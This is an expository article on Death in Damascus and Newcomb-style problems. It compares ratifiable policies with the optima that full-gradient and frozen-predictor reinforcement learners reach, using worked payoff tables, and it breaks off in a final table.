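# Unratifiable and unstable stationary points of gradient ascent in Death in Damascus problems

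## What are Death in Damascus, ratifiability and gradient ascent?

Death in Damascus is a problem in decision theory, the study of rational choice. Death has predicted which of two cities a traveller will be in tomorrow and will wait for him there. The traveller knows this and must pick a city, but as soon as he settles on one, he has reason to prefer the other. Philosophers call a choice *ratifiable* if the agent still wants to carry it out after making it and learning from it what the predictor has probably done. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, credits the concept to Richard Jeffrey, who introduced it in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*.

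Gradient ascent is an optimization method common in machine learning. A learner starts with some probability of taking each action and repeatedly shifts those probabilities in the direction that raises its average reward fastest. A traveller who may toss a coin to choose his destination also has probabilities to set, so both ratifiability and gradient ascent apply to him, and one can ask whether they lead to the same probabilities.

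### The story and its instability

Gibbard and Harper (1978) brought the tale into decision theory in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death knocks on his door the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Somerset Maugham used a version in his 1933 play *Sheppey*, and Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, traces other versions, set in different cities, to the ninth century.

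Gibbard and Harper turned the tale into a decision problem by giving Death an appointment book, which he fills in weeks ahead using highly reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if the book names the city he is in. He cannot now change the book, but his being in Aleppo would be strong evidence that it names Aleppo.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) gives a numerical example of the resulting instability. The traveller values her life at $1,000 and must pay $1 to flee. If she is 90% sure that she will stay, she is also 90% sure that Death is in Damascus. Staying is then worth $100 to her and fleeing is worth $899, so she leans towards fleeing. But as she becomes surer that she will flee, she also becomes surer that Death is in Aleppo, and staying starts to look better. The two options have equal value only when she gives staying a probability of 0.5005. These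 calculations follow causal decision theory, which rates an act by what it would bring about and holds fixed whatever the act cannot influence, in this case Death's prediction.

### What the predictor knows

Whether tossing a coin can save the traveller depends on what Death can foresee. Death is a perfect predictor in Soares and Levinstein's version, so if the traveller decides with a mental coin that looks random only to her, Death knows how it will land and she dies every time. Soares and Levinstein contrast this with a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, in which she can buy a truly indeterministic coin. Death foresees the purchase but can only guess the result of the toss, so she survives half the time. Schwarz (2017), in *Dicing with death*, scores survival at 10 and death at 0. A traveller who remains evenly undecided until something settles his choice then averages 5 if Death cannot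 foresee what settles it, and 0 if Death can.

The same ambiguity affects Newcomb's problem, an older puzzle about prediction. An agent may take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Robert Nozick, who first discussed the puzzle in print in 1969, stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomizes. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, finds that restriction unmotivated and considers the problem without it. Suppose an agent decides to take one box with probability 0.8, using a method whose outcome nobody can foresee, and the predictor recognizes such agents and always predicts one box for them. The prediction is right only if she draws one box. Once she knows her own probabilities, she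 learns nothing more about the contents of the opaque box from the action she draws.

An agent's *policy*, written π, is the set of probabilities with which it takes each available action. Neal mentions a proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in which a predictor who foresees one-boxing with probability p fills the opaque box with probability p. This is a *sampling predictor*, which draws its prediction from the agent's policy, independently of the action the agent samples. Such a predictor can know the policy exactly and still often mispredict the action. With two actions, the prediction and the action agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 at p = 0.2 and 0.5 at p = 0.5. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, add an adjustable accuracy α, so that the predictor expects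 one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). This equals p at α = 1 and one half at α = 0.5, whatever the policy.

In Death in Damascus, mixing can help only if Death can't foresee the sampled action. If he can, every mixture has an expected payoff of zero, just as the pure choices do, so a learner has no gradient to follow. If he knows only the probabilities, a mixture can have a higher expected payoff than either pure choice. From here on, we consider predictors that respond to the policy but can't foresee the sampled action.

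### The Newcomblike decision process

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) gave such problems a general form in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. They extended the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent collects rewards and moves between states depending on its current state and action. In their *Newcomblike decision process*, the rewards and moves may also depend directly on the agent's policy. They consider predicting the policy more realistic for AI than predicting single actions, because a program can act pseudo-randomly, and anyone with its source code can still predict the distribution it draws from.

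With only one state, the model reduces to a list of actions and a random reward R(a, π) for each action a and policy π. The reward has a definition even for actions that π never takes, and ratifiability needs this, because it turns on what those actions would have earned. Two averages matter:

- The *action value* q(a; π) is the average of R(a, π), that is, the average reward of taking action a when the predictor has responded to π.
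- The *expected return* J(π) is the average reward of following π when the predictor has responded to π. It equals the sum of π(a) · q(a; π) over all actions.

The optimal policy is the one with the highest J. A policy is *ratifiable* if it gives positive probability only to actions with the highest action value given that policy. Bell and colleagues call this strong ratifiability. A policy is *weakly ratifiable* if all the actions it plays have equal value, regardless of the values of the other actions, so any policy that always plays the same action is weakly ratifiable. Philosophers call the policy the decision and the sampled action the act that the decision selects. They disagree about whether rationality requires ratifiability.

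### The symmetric case

Let survival pay 10 and death 0, as Bell and colleagues do, and let p be the probability of going to Aleppo. Death, as a sampling predictor, waits in Aleppo with probability p and in Damascus with probability 1 − p. Someone in Damascus survives when Death is in Aleppo, and the other way round, so

q(Damascus) = 10p and q(Aleppo) = 10(1 − p).

Weighting each value by the probability of the action gives

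J(p) = (1 − p) · 10p + p · 10(1 − p) = 20p(1 − p).

| p (Aleppo) | q(Damascus) | q(Aleppo) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

At p = 0.2 the traveller draws Damascus four times in five, and each time he would rather switch, because Aleppo is worth 8 and Damascus 2. Staying in Damascus for certain (p = 0) is weakly ratifiable because it plays only one action, but it is not ratifiable, because Aleppo is then worth 10 and Damascus 0. The two actions have equal value only at p = 0.5, which is therefore the only ratifiable policy and also the peak of J.

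Ratification at that point is a fairly weak endorsement. Yudkowsky (2017) points out in *Death in Damascus* that an agent who expects to mix evenly finds every other mixture equally attractive, so causal decision theory needs an extra rule to keep him at 50–50. If Death's prediction stays fixed at a fair coin toss, going to Aleppo with probability 0.8 also earns 5, but it earns only 3.2 once Death has responded to the change.

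### Does a ratifiable policy always exist?

Bell and colleagues proved that every continuous Newcomblike decision process has at least one ratifiable policy. A process is continuous if its rewards and transitions depend continuously on the policy. For each policy π, their proof holds the environment's response to π fixed and takes the set of policies that are optimal given that response. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some policy belongs to its own set. This policy is optimal given the environment's response to it, so it is ratifiable.

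In the symmetric case, when p is below 0.5, Death is more likely to be in Damascus, so the only best reply is to go to Aleppo for certain. When p is above 0.5, the only best reply is to stay in Damascus for certain. At exactly 0.5, every policy is a best reply, including 0.5 itself. If the payoffs are fixed, a sampling predictor always meets the continuity condition, because its prediction probabilities change continuously with the policy.

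A problem can have more than one ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues give a coordination game in which the agent's partner samples from the same policy as the agent. Both receive 2 if they both play a, 1 if they both play b, and nothing if they differ. Always playing a, always playing b, and playing a with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable, with expected returns of 2, 1 and 2/3 respectively.

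Without continuity, there may be no ratifiable policy. Suppose that Death stops sampling and always goes to the more probable city, choosing Damascus in a tie. If p is at most 0.5, Death is in Damascus, so the only best reply is to flee to Aleppo with certainty, which means p = 1. If p is above 0.5, Death is in Aleppo, so the only best reply is to stay in Damascus with certainty, which means p = 0. No policy is therefore a best reply to the response it provokes. The best policy is still p = 0.5, which earns 5, while every other p earns less. So in a discontinuous problem, the best policy can be unratifiable simply because no policy is ratifiable.

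### Climbing the return

Gradient ascent follows the slope of J, which is 20(1 − 2p) in the symmetric case. This slope, the *full gradient*, is the sum of two terms. The first is the *frozen-predictor gradient*, the rate at which the return would change if Death's response stayed fixed. Raising p moves probability from Damascus to Aleppo, so this rate is q(Aleppo) − q(Damascus) = 10(1 − 2p). The second is the *prediction effect*, the rate at which the return changes because Death responds to p. As p rises, q(Damascus) rises at rate 10 and q(Aleppo) falls at rate 10. Weighted by the traveller's probability of being in each city, these changes contribute 10(1 − p) − 10p, which is also 10(1 − 2p).

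A learner that adjusted p directly might push it below 0 or above 1. A *softmax policy* avoids this by giving each action an adjustable number θ, its *logit*, and making the action's probability proportional to exp(θ). In Lattimore (2026), *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, the learner starts with all logits at zero, so all actions are equally likely. In symmetric Death in Damascus, that start is already the peak, so it is more instructive to start at p = 0.2, with a logit of 0 for Damascus and −1.386 for Aleppo.

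One step of gradient ascent from p = 0.2 starts with the slope of J with respect to p, which is 20 × 0.6 = 12. Converting this into slopes for the logits requires the effect of each logit on p. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives the derivative of an action's log-probability with respect to its own logit as one minus its probability, and with respect to another action's logit as minus that other action's probability. Multiplying these derivatives by p gives an effect on p of p(1 − p) = 0.16 for Aleppo's logit and −0.16 for Damascus's. The slopes of J are therefore 12 × 0.16 = 1.92 and −1.92. With a step size of 0.1, Aleppo's logit rises by 0.192 to −1.194 and Damascus's falls to −0.192. This raises p to about 0.268 and the expected return from 3.2 to about 3.93.

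Further steps move p towards 0.5, where the slope is zero and the updates stop. If the learner had used the frozen-predictor gradient, which is half as large, its first step would have moved p only to about 0.232, but p would still have been moving towards 0.5.

A *stationary point* is a policy from which no small permitted change raises expected return to first order. It may be a maximum, as here, a minimum, or a *saddle point*, from which return rises in some directions and falls in others. A saddle needs at least three actions, because with two the policy can move only along a line. A permitted change cannot make any probability negative, so a pure policy can be stationary even on a steep slope if the only way to raise return would require a negative probability. In the symmetric case, neither pure policy is stationary. At p = 0, for instance, return initially rises at rate 20 as the traveller's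 probability of going to Aleppo increases.

The frozen-predictor gradient and the prediction effect are equal here at every p, so both are zero at p = 0.5. This happens because the problem is symmetric, in that swapping the names of the two cities doesn't change it. Ratifiability depends on the action values with Death's response held fixed, whereas the best policy also depends on how that response changes with the policy. Must the best policy and the ratifiable policy still coincide if the payoffs or predictions treat the two cities differently but vary continuously with the policy?

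## When is the best policy one whose sampled actions the agent would reject?

The best policy and the ratifiable policy can differ even when payoffs and predictions vary continuously with the policy. They differ, for example, when the traveller must pay a small fee to flee. An agent who follows the best policy will then sometimes sample an action and wish he had sampled another.

### Two conditions on a mixture

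The full gradient splits into two terms for any number of actions. Applying the product rule to J(π) = Σ_b π(b) q(b; π) gives

∂J/∂π(a) = q(a; π) + Σ_b π(b) ∂q(b; π)/∂π(a).

The first term is the frozen-predictor gradient and the second is the prediction effect. Because the probabilities sum to one, raising one means lowering another, so only differences between the actions' entries matter. The slopes in the symmetric case were Aleppo's entry minus Damascus's.

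The same split appears in performative prediction, a branch of machine learning about models that change the data they later face. A bank that scores applicants by their number of credit lines, for example, may lead people to open more of them. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, divide the gradient of a model's loss into a part that holds the data fixed and a part that accounts for the data's response. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, illustrate the two parts with a surface. For policies, the height of the surface at (π, π′) is the average reward of following π when the predictor has responded to π′. J is the height along the diagonal, where π = π′. The frozen-predictor gradient is the slope when only the first coordinate moves, and the full gradient is the slope along the diagonal.

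In problems with many states, a policy can also change the transition probabilities between them. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the formula for that case, which adds two terms to the usual policy-gradient term, one for how the rewards respond to the policy and one for how the transitions do.

Suppose that the best policy plays every action. No small shift of probability from one action to another can raise the return, so the full gradient must be the same for every action. The full gradient is the sum of the action value and the prediction effect, so the action values are equal, as ratifiability requires, exactly when the prediction effects are equal. When the prediction effects differ, the actions with larger ones have lower values, and the agent would reject those actions after drawing them. The optimum includes them because of how their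 probability affects the prediction.

For an action that the best policy never plays, the condition is only that its full gradient doesn't exceed that of the played actions. Its action value can still exceed theirs if its prediction effect is low enough.

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) defines stationary policies by the same one-sided test. Chen and Huang call a policy *performatively optimal* if it earns the most reward once the environment has responded to it, and *performatively stable* if it is the best policy in the environment it induces. With a single state, the stable policies are exactly the ratifiable ones. They point out that an optimal policy must be stationary but need not be stable, and that a stable policy need not be optimal.

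### Payoff tables and symmetry

For a sampling predictor, the payoffs fit in a table U, where U(a, b) is the reward for taking action a when the predictor has predicted b. The prediction is b with probability π(b), so in matrix notation

- the action values are Uπ,
- the expected return is J = πᵀUπ,
- the full gradient is (U + Uᵀ)π.

Subtracting the action values from the full gradient leaves the prediction effect, Uᵀπ, where Uᵀ is the table with its rows and columns exchanged. The entry of Uᵀπ for action a is Σ_b π(b) U(b, a), the policy's average payoff if the predictor always predicted a. For example, the prediction effect of going to Aleppo is the traveller's average payoff when Death is waiting in Aleppo.

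A table is symmetric if U(a, b) = U(b, a) for every pair of actions. The full gradient is then 2Uπ, twice the action values, so a policy is stationary if and only if it is ratifiable. In particular, every optimum is ratifiable.

Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus has a symmetric table. Their variant, which pays 5 instead of 0 for meeting Death in Aleppo, treats the cities differently, but its table is still symmetric because the change is on the diagonal, where action and prediction agree. If p is the probability of going to Aleppo, the action values are q(Damascus) = 10p and q(Aleppo) = 10 − 5p, which are equal at p = 2/3. The return, J = 20p − 15p², also peaks at p = 2/3, where both actions are worth 6.67. Bell and colleagues wanted to distinguish a learner that had found the ratifiable policy from one that was mixing evenly. The variant allows this, but it can't be used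 to distinguish the ratifiable policy from the optimal one, because both have p = 2/3.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, proved a more general result about teams. In these teams, all players share one payoff and use the same policy, and swapping players leaves the payoff unchanged. If no small change to the shared policy raises the payoff, then no player can gain by deviating alone, however far. A sampling predictor with a symmetric table is the two-player case, with the prediction as the second player's action.

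Their proof relies on symmetry. Suppose one player could gain by switching to action a, and every player instead shifts a small probability ε towards a. The chance that this alters exactly one player's action is proportional to ε, while the chance that it alters two is proportional to ε², which is negligible when ε is small. By symmetry, altering one player's action helps on average whichever player it is, so the shared policy wasn't a local optimum. This step fails when the table is asymmetric, because changing the traveller's action may help him while the same change in Death's prediction hurts him.

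The converse of their theorem is false. In Bell and colleagues' coordination game, playing a with probability p gives a return of 2p² + (1 − p)². The policy with p = 1/3 is ratifiable, but it minimizes this return. Evolutionary stability, a condition from evolutionary game theory, excludes such points. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it resists invasion by a small group using any other. For symmetric tables, these strategies are exactly the strict local maxima of πᵀUπ, by a 1988 theorem of Hofbauer and Sigmund that *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights* (2016) restates.

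A slightly asymmetric table allows only slight regret. Emmons and colleagues show that if the players' payoffs differ by at most ε, a deviating player can gain at most some constant times ε, where the constant depends on the game. For a sampling predictor, the constant is easy to find. At an optimum, the full gradient of every played action equals 2J, and that of an unplayed action is at most 2J. It follows that

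q(a; π) − J(π) ≤ ½ Σ_b π(b) [U(a, b) − U(b, a)],

with equality for the actions that the optimum plays. If exchanging action and prediction never changes the payoff by more than δ, no action can beat the optimum's average by more than δ/2.

A biased predictor can separate the best policy from the ratifiable one, just as biased payoffs can. Suppose the payoffs are the plain 10 and 0, but Death leans towards Damascus and waits in Aleppo with probability 0.8p rather than p. Then q(Damascus) = 8p and q(Aleppo) = 10 − 8p, so the ratifiable policy is p = 0.625, with a return of 5. The return J = 18p − 16p² peaks at p = 0.5625, where it is 5.0625. At that peak Aleppo is worth 5.5 and Damascus 4.5, so the traveller would reject Damascus. Errors that are equally likely in both directions, like those of the adjustable-accuracy predictor in Aryal and colleagues, keep the effective table symmetric and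 don't separate the two policies.

### A fee for fleeing

Suppose now that fleeing to Aleppo costs c, whether or not the traveller survives. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) has a version in which flight costs $1,000, but Death there foresees the action itself, so mixing can't help. If Death samples from the policy instead, the payoffs are:

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
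| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 10 − c | −c |

The two entries off the diagonal differ by c, so the table is no longer symmetric. The action values are q(Damascus) = 10p and q(Aleppo) = 10(1 − p) − c. They are equal at

p = 1/2 − c/20,

which is the ratifiable policy. The return is J = 20p(1 − p) − cp, with slope 20 − 40p − c, so the optimum is

p = 1/2 − c/40.

With c = 2, the optimal traveller flees with probability 0.45 and earns 4.05 on average, compared with 0.40 and 4.00 for the ratifiable traveller. At the optimum, Damascus is worth 4.5 and Aleppo 3.5, so a traveller who draws Aleppo would rather stay. This loss of 1 is exactly offset because fleeing more often makes Death more likely to be in Aleppo. The traveller's policy earns 4.6 on average when Death is there and 3.6 when Death is in Damascus. Always staying in Damascus would earn 4.5 if Death's prediction stayed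 fixed, but nothing once Death had responded to the change.

The fee moves the ratifiable policy twice as far from an even mixture as it moves the optimum. The full gradient is the sum of the frozen-predictor gradient, 10 − 20p − c, and the prediction effect, 10 − 20p. Adding them doubles the pull towards even mixing but not the fee, which is missing from the prediction effect because the traveller pays the same amount wherever Death is. The same factor of two appears in an example from Izzo and colleagues, where a model with one parameter θ has a loss of θ times a data value that averages a₁θ + a₀. If the data are held fixed, the slope of the average loss is a₁θ + a₀, which is zero at θ = −a₀/a₁. Including the data's response to θ changes the slope to 2a₁θ + a₀, which is zero at half that value.

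Larger fees produce a larger gap:

| Fee c | Ratifiable p | Return | Optimal p | Return | Damascus at the optimum | Aleppo at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4.00 | 0.45 | 4.05 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.35 | 2.45 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 2.0 | −4.0 |

For fees c up to 10, the ratifiable policy earns c²/80 less than the optimal policy, while the traveller who draws Aleppo under the optimal policy regrets it by c/2. When the fee is small, this regret is much larger than the difference in earnings between the two policies.

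In the last row, the fee of 12 exceeds the value of surviving, so even a successful flight earns the traveller −2, which is worse than the 0 he gets for dying at home. Under the best policy, he still flees one time in five. This puts Death in Aleppo one time in five, so the traveller, who is usually at home, often survives. He earns 0.8 on average, whereas a traveller who never flees always dies and earns 0.

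*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) gives a similar example with one state and two actions. If a policy plays a with probability θ, the reward is 1/2 − εθ for a and 1/2 + εθ for b, for a small positive ε. Always playing b is stable and yields 1/2 per step, but playing a with probability 1/4 yields the maximum, 1/2 + ε/8. At ε = 0.2 the maximum is 0.525, with a yielding 0.45 and b yielding 0.55. The payoff table is again asymmetric, since playing b when the prediction is a yields 0.7 and playing a when the prediction is b yields 0.5.

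An agent can check whether its policy is ratifiable without trying another policy, because it needs only the action values that the current policy induces, including those of actions it rarely or never takes. Optimality is harder to check. *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that data from one deployed model generally provide no information about how another would perform after deployment. A traveller who flees with probability 0.45 and records his payoffs will find an average of 4.5 for staying and 3.5 for fleeing. He could infer from these averages that he should flee less, but he couldn't learn from them that doing so would lower his return. Whether a learning algorithm makes the same mistake depends on which gradient it estimates.

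### A reward for being hard to predict

With a fee of 2, insisting on ratifiability costs the traveller only 0.05. The cost can be far larger. Bell and colleagues give a problem with two actions in which, if p is the probability of a₁,

q(a₁) = 1 − 100(p − 1/2)² and q(a₂) = −100(p − 1/2)².

The quadratic penalty depends only on the policy, so it is the same for both actions. A predictor could produce it by drawing twice from the policy, then paying the agent 25 if the draws differ and charging 25 if they match. Action a₁ also always pays 1 more than a₂.

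The return is J = p − 100(p − 1/2)², with slope 1 − 200(p − 1/2). It peaks at p = 101/200, where it is 0.5025. At that policy a₁ is worth 0.9975 and a₂ is worth −0.0025, so the agent would reject a₂, which it samples with probability 99/200. Under every policy a₁ is worth 1 more than a₂, so the only ratifiable policy is to always play a₁, which is completely predictable and returns −24.

Bell and colleagues used the problem to show that an optimum may not be even weakly ratifiable, since this one plays two actions of unequal value. Requiring ratifiability can also lower the return by an arbitrarily large amount. If K replaces the 100, the optimum is 1/2 + 1/(2K), which approaches an even mixture as K grows, and its return stays slightly above 1/2. The ratifiable policy returns 1 − K/4, which falls without bound. The agent's regret on drawing a₂ is 1 for every K.

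### When the agent rejects every draw

In the problems so far, the agent who follows the best policy is content with some of his draws. The traveller who pays a fee of 2, for example, regrets drawing Aleppo but not Damascus. If a policy plays every available action, the agent must be content with at least one of them, because one must have the highest value. He can reject every action he draws only if an action he never plays is better than all of them.

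A third option for the traveller creates such a case. Let X be a shelter outside both cities, and let a sampling predictor choose the column:

| | Predicts D | Predicts A | Predicts X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damascus (D) | 0 | 10 | −20 |
| Aleppo (A) | 10 | 0 | −20 |
| Shelter (X) | 6 | 6 | −19 |

The shelter is fairly good if Death expects the traveller in a city. If Death expects him in the shelter, the traveller suffers wherever he goes.

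For any given probability x of choosing the shelter, splitting the rest evenly between the cities gives the highest return, which is 5 − 24x. The optimum is therefore (1/2, 1/2, 0), with a return of 5. At this policy the three actions compare as follows:

| | Action value | Prediction effect | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damascus | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Aleppo | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Shelter | 6 | −20 | −14 |

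Whichever city the traveller draws, he would rather go to the shelter and earn 6, so the policy isn't ratifiable. It is weakly ratifiable, because the two cities are worth the same. If he acted on his preference by choosing the shelter with probability 0.01, his return would rise from 5 to 5.01 with the prediction held fixed, but it would fall to 4.76 once Death responded.

No policy that ever chooses a city is ratifiable. Under every prediction, the shelter returns exactly 1 more than a fair coin toss between the cities (6 against 5 if Death expects a city, and −19 against −20 if he expects the shelter). A city can therefore be worth at least as much as the shelter only if Death is more likely to expect the traveller in the other city. The traveller would then have to choose that other city more often, even though it is worth less, and a ratifiable policy never chooses an action that is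 worth less than another. Going to the shelter for certain is therefore the only ratifiable policy. It returns −19, the lowest return of any policy in the problem.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) proved in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the same can happen in performative prediction, with an arbitrarily large gap between the stable point and the best one. In one instance of their construction, with a single parameter θ, the loss is θ² − 1.5θθ′ when the data have responded to θ′. This loss is lowest at θ = 0.75θ′, so only θ = 0 minimizes the loss it induces. But when the data respond to θ itself, the loss is −0.5θ², which is highest at θ = 0, so every other value is better. The gap between θ = 0 and the best value grows with the range of θ that the problem allows.

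The choice between tossing a coin and going to the shelter has the structure of Newcomb's problem. Going to the shelter adds 1 whatever Death predicts, just as taking the transparent box adds its contents, but the traveller loses 25 if Death predicts the shelter. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains 5 and the opaque one 10. If p is the probability of taking one box, then q(one box) = 10p, q(two boxes) = 10p + 5 and J = 5 + 5p. The optimum is therefore the pure policy of always taking one box, which returns 10, although taking both would be worth 15 at that policy. The only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, which returns 5. As in the shelter problem, the optimum is weakly ratifiable and the agent would reject every action it samples.

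In Newcomb's problem, the best policy can be one whose actions the agent would reject even if the predictor is barely better than chance. With the standard payoffs of $1,000 and $1,000,000 and a predictor of accuracy α, the expected return changes with the probability p of one-boxing at rate 1,000,000(2α − 1) − 1,000. One-boxing is therefore optimal whenever α exceeds 0.5005, although two-boxing is worth $1,000 more under any fixed prediction. Aryal and colleagues built an agent that finds the optimum in their version of the problem. It rates each policy by the lowest average return that its hypotheses allow, so it compares whole policies instead of learning a value for each action.

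Game theorists draw the same contrast with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the other player follows the same policy as the agent, that policy is ratifiable exactly when the pair forms a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by deviating alone. Always defecting is the only ratifiable policy. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) defines a "mixed Kantian agent" as one who chooses the mixture that would be best for it if everyone played it. Like an agent facing a sampling predictor, this agent maximizes πᵀUπ, and in the standard dilemma it cooperates.

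## Which gradient learners reach an unratifiable peak?

A learner that follows the full gradient can converge to the best policy even if that policy is unratifiable, whereas one that follows the frozen-predictor gradient moves away from an unratifiable optimum even if it starts there. Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates the frozen-predictor gradient because it assumes that the environment responds to the agent's actions but not to its policy.

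### Two rules of motion

In the earlier example, the traveller flees to Aleppo with probability p and pays a fee of 2 for fleeing. With a small step size η, a full-gradient learner adds η(18 − 40p) to p at each step, and a frozen-gradient learner adds η(8 − 20p).

| p | Return J | Full gradient | Frozen-predictor gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.80 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.40 | 4.00 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.42 | 4.03 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
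| 0.45 | 4.05 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.60 | 3.60 | −6 | −4 |

Both learners improve on a poor starting policy, and for most values of p they move in the same direction. They disagree only when p is between 0.40, the ratifiable policy, and 0.45, the peak, where the full gradient points up towards the peak and the frozen-predictor gradient points down towards the ratifiable policy. A frozen-predictor learner that starts at p = 0.2 stops short of the peak. If it starts at p = 0.6 with η = 0.01, it passes the peak on its seventh step and continues towards 0.40, losing 0.05 of return after the peak.

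For small steps, the frozen-gradient learner's return changes at a rate proportional to the product of the two slopes, so it falls exactly when the slopes have opposite signs. With a softmax policy, converting the slopes into logit updates multiplies both by the same positive factor. This changes how fast the learners move, but they still settle at 0.45 and 0.40.

### Which algorithms estimate which gradient

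REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient algorithm. It samples an action, observes the reward, and changes each logit by η times the reward times the derivative of the sampled action's log-probability. Suppose the traveller uses it at p = 0.45, where fleeing earns 3.5 on average and staying earns 4.5. The derivative for Aleppo's logit is 0.55 when he flees and −0.45 when he stays, so the average push on that logit, before multiplying by η, is

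0.45 × 3.5 × 0.55 − 0.55 × 4.5 × 0.45 = −0.2475.

This is the frozen-predictor gradient, −1, multiplied by p(1 − p) = 0.2475. REINFORCE differentiates only the action probabilities and treats the reward as a constant, so it has no term for the effect of the logits on Death's prediction. The missing term would be zero if nobody predicted the policy.

A learner can measure the full gradient by perturbing its whole policy and redeploying it. The traveller might flee with probability 0.46 until Death has adjusted, record his average reward, and then do the same with 0.44. Both policies average 4.048, so he estimates a slope of zero and stays at 0.45.

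This works only if Death adjusts to each trial policy. If Death responds slowly and the traveller switches between the two policies every day, the prediction stays at about 0.45. The trial policies then earn 4.04 and 4.06, so the estimated slope is −1, which is the frozen gradient rather than the full one.

A learner can also model the predictor's response, then calculate the missing term and add it. Izzo and colleagues do this in supervised learning with an algorithm called performative gradient descent. They present it as the first algorithm with a proof of convergence to the performatively optimal point. By contrast, *Performative Prediction* analyses repeated gradient descent, the supervised counterpart of the frozen-gradient learner, which takes each step on the data that the previous model induced.

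### Climbing to a return of −24

A learner that follows the frozen-predictor gradient loses far more in Bell and colleagues' problem with the quadratic penalty. There, a₁ is always worth 1 more than a₂, so the frozen-predictor gradient in p, the probability of a₁, is 1 at every policy. This learner raises p to 1, while one that follows the full gradient reaches the peak at p = 0.505.

Suppose a frozen-gradient learner starts at that peak, where the return is 0.5025, and raises p by 0.01 at each step. The first step would raise the return to 0.5125 if the predictor's response stayed fixed, but the return falls to 0.4925 once the predictor responds. The second step would again gain 0.01 under a fixed response, but the return falls to 0.4625. After ten steps the return is about −0.5, and after fifty the learner plays a₁ for certain and earns −24.

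At every step, the learner's signal correctly shows that a₁ earns 1 more than a₂ under the current prediction. But raising p also increases the penalty, which lowers the value of both actions equally, so comparing the actions does not reveal the loss. Many versions of REINFORCE subtract a running average of past rewards to reduce noise. This average falls along with the return, so the loss disappears from the update.

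On Kehrenberg and colleagues' surface over (π, π′), the learner steps uphill in the π direction. The predictor's response then moves it in the π′ direction, which may lower the return by more than the learner's step raised it. A plot of the return over time would immediately show any such decline, but the update rule doesn't use that information.

### Learners that estimate action values

Bell and colleagues proved that *value-based* learners can settle only at ratifiable policies. These learners keep an estimate Q(a) of each action's value and mostly choose actions with high estimates. For example, an ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks another action at random. Another common rule makes each action's probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/β) and shrinks β towards zero. This rule is also called softmax, but its probabilities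 come from value estimates instead of logits updated by gradient ascent.

Their Theorem 2 makes two assumptions about the learner:

- It is greedy in the limit. For any δ > 0, the probability of choosing an action whose estimate is at least δ below the highest estimate tends to zero.
- Its estimates are accurate in the limit. If its policy converges to some π∞, then Q(a) converges to q(a; π∞) for every action a.

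By the theorem, if the learner's policy converges, the limit π∞ is ratifiable. In a problem with many states, this holds in every state that the learner visits infinitely often.

To see why, suppose some action is worth δ less than the best action under π∞. The estimates become accurate, so the estimate for the worse action eventually stays at least δ/2 below the highest estimate. The learner also becomes greedy, so the probability of the worse action tends to zero. Therefore π∞ gives positive probability only to actions with the highest value.

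The accuracy assumption is fairly mild. Bell and colleagues show that it holds in continuous problems for three standard ways of updating the estimates (Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA) if the learner tries every action infinitely often and uses suitable learning rates.

Theorem 5 does not require the learner to keep trying every action. If the learner's estimates are accurate for the actions it takes infinitely often, the limit is weakly ratifiable. The proof is the same for the actions that π∞ plays, because the learner takes those infinitely often, but its estimate for an action it abandons may stay wrong forever.

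An agent can profit from such an error. Suppose a learner in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem takes both boxes for a long time and estimates their value at 5. It then takes one box often enough for the predictor to adapt, and finds that this is worth 10. If it stops exploring, it never discovers that taking both boxes would now yield 15, so it stays at the optimum. If it keeps exploring, it discovers this and can converge only to taking both boxes, which earns 5.

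The theorems have different consequences for the optima in the earlier examples:

| Problem | Optimum | Can a learner converge to it under Theorem 2? | Under Theorem 5? |
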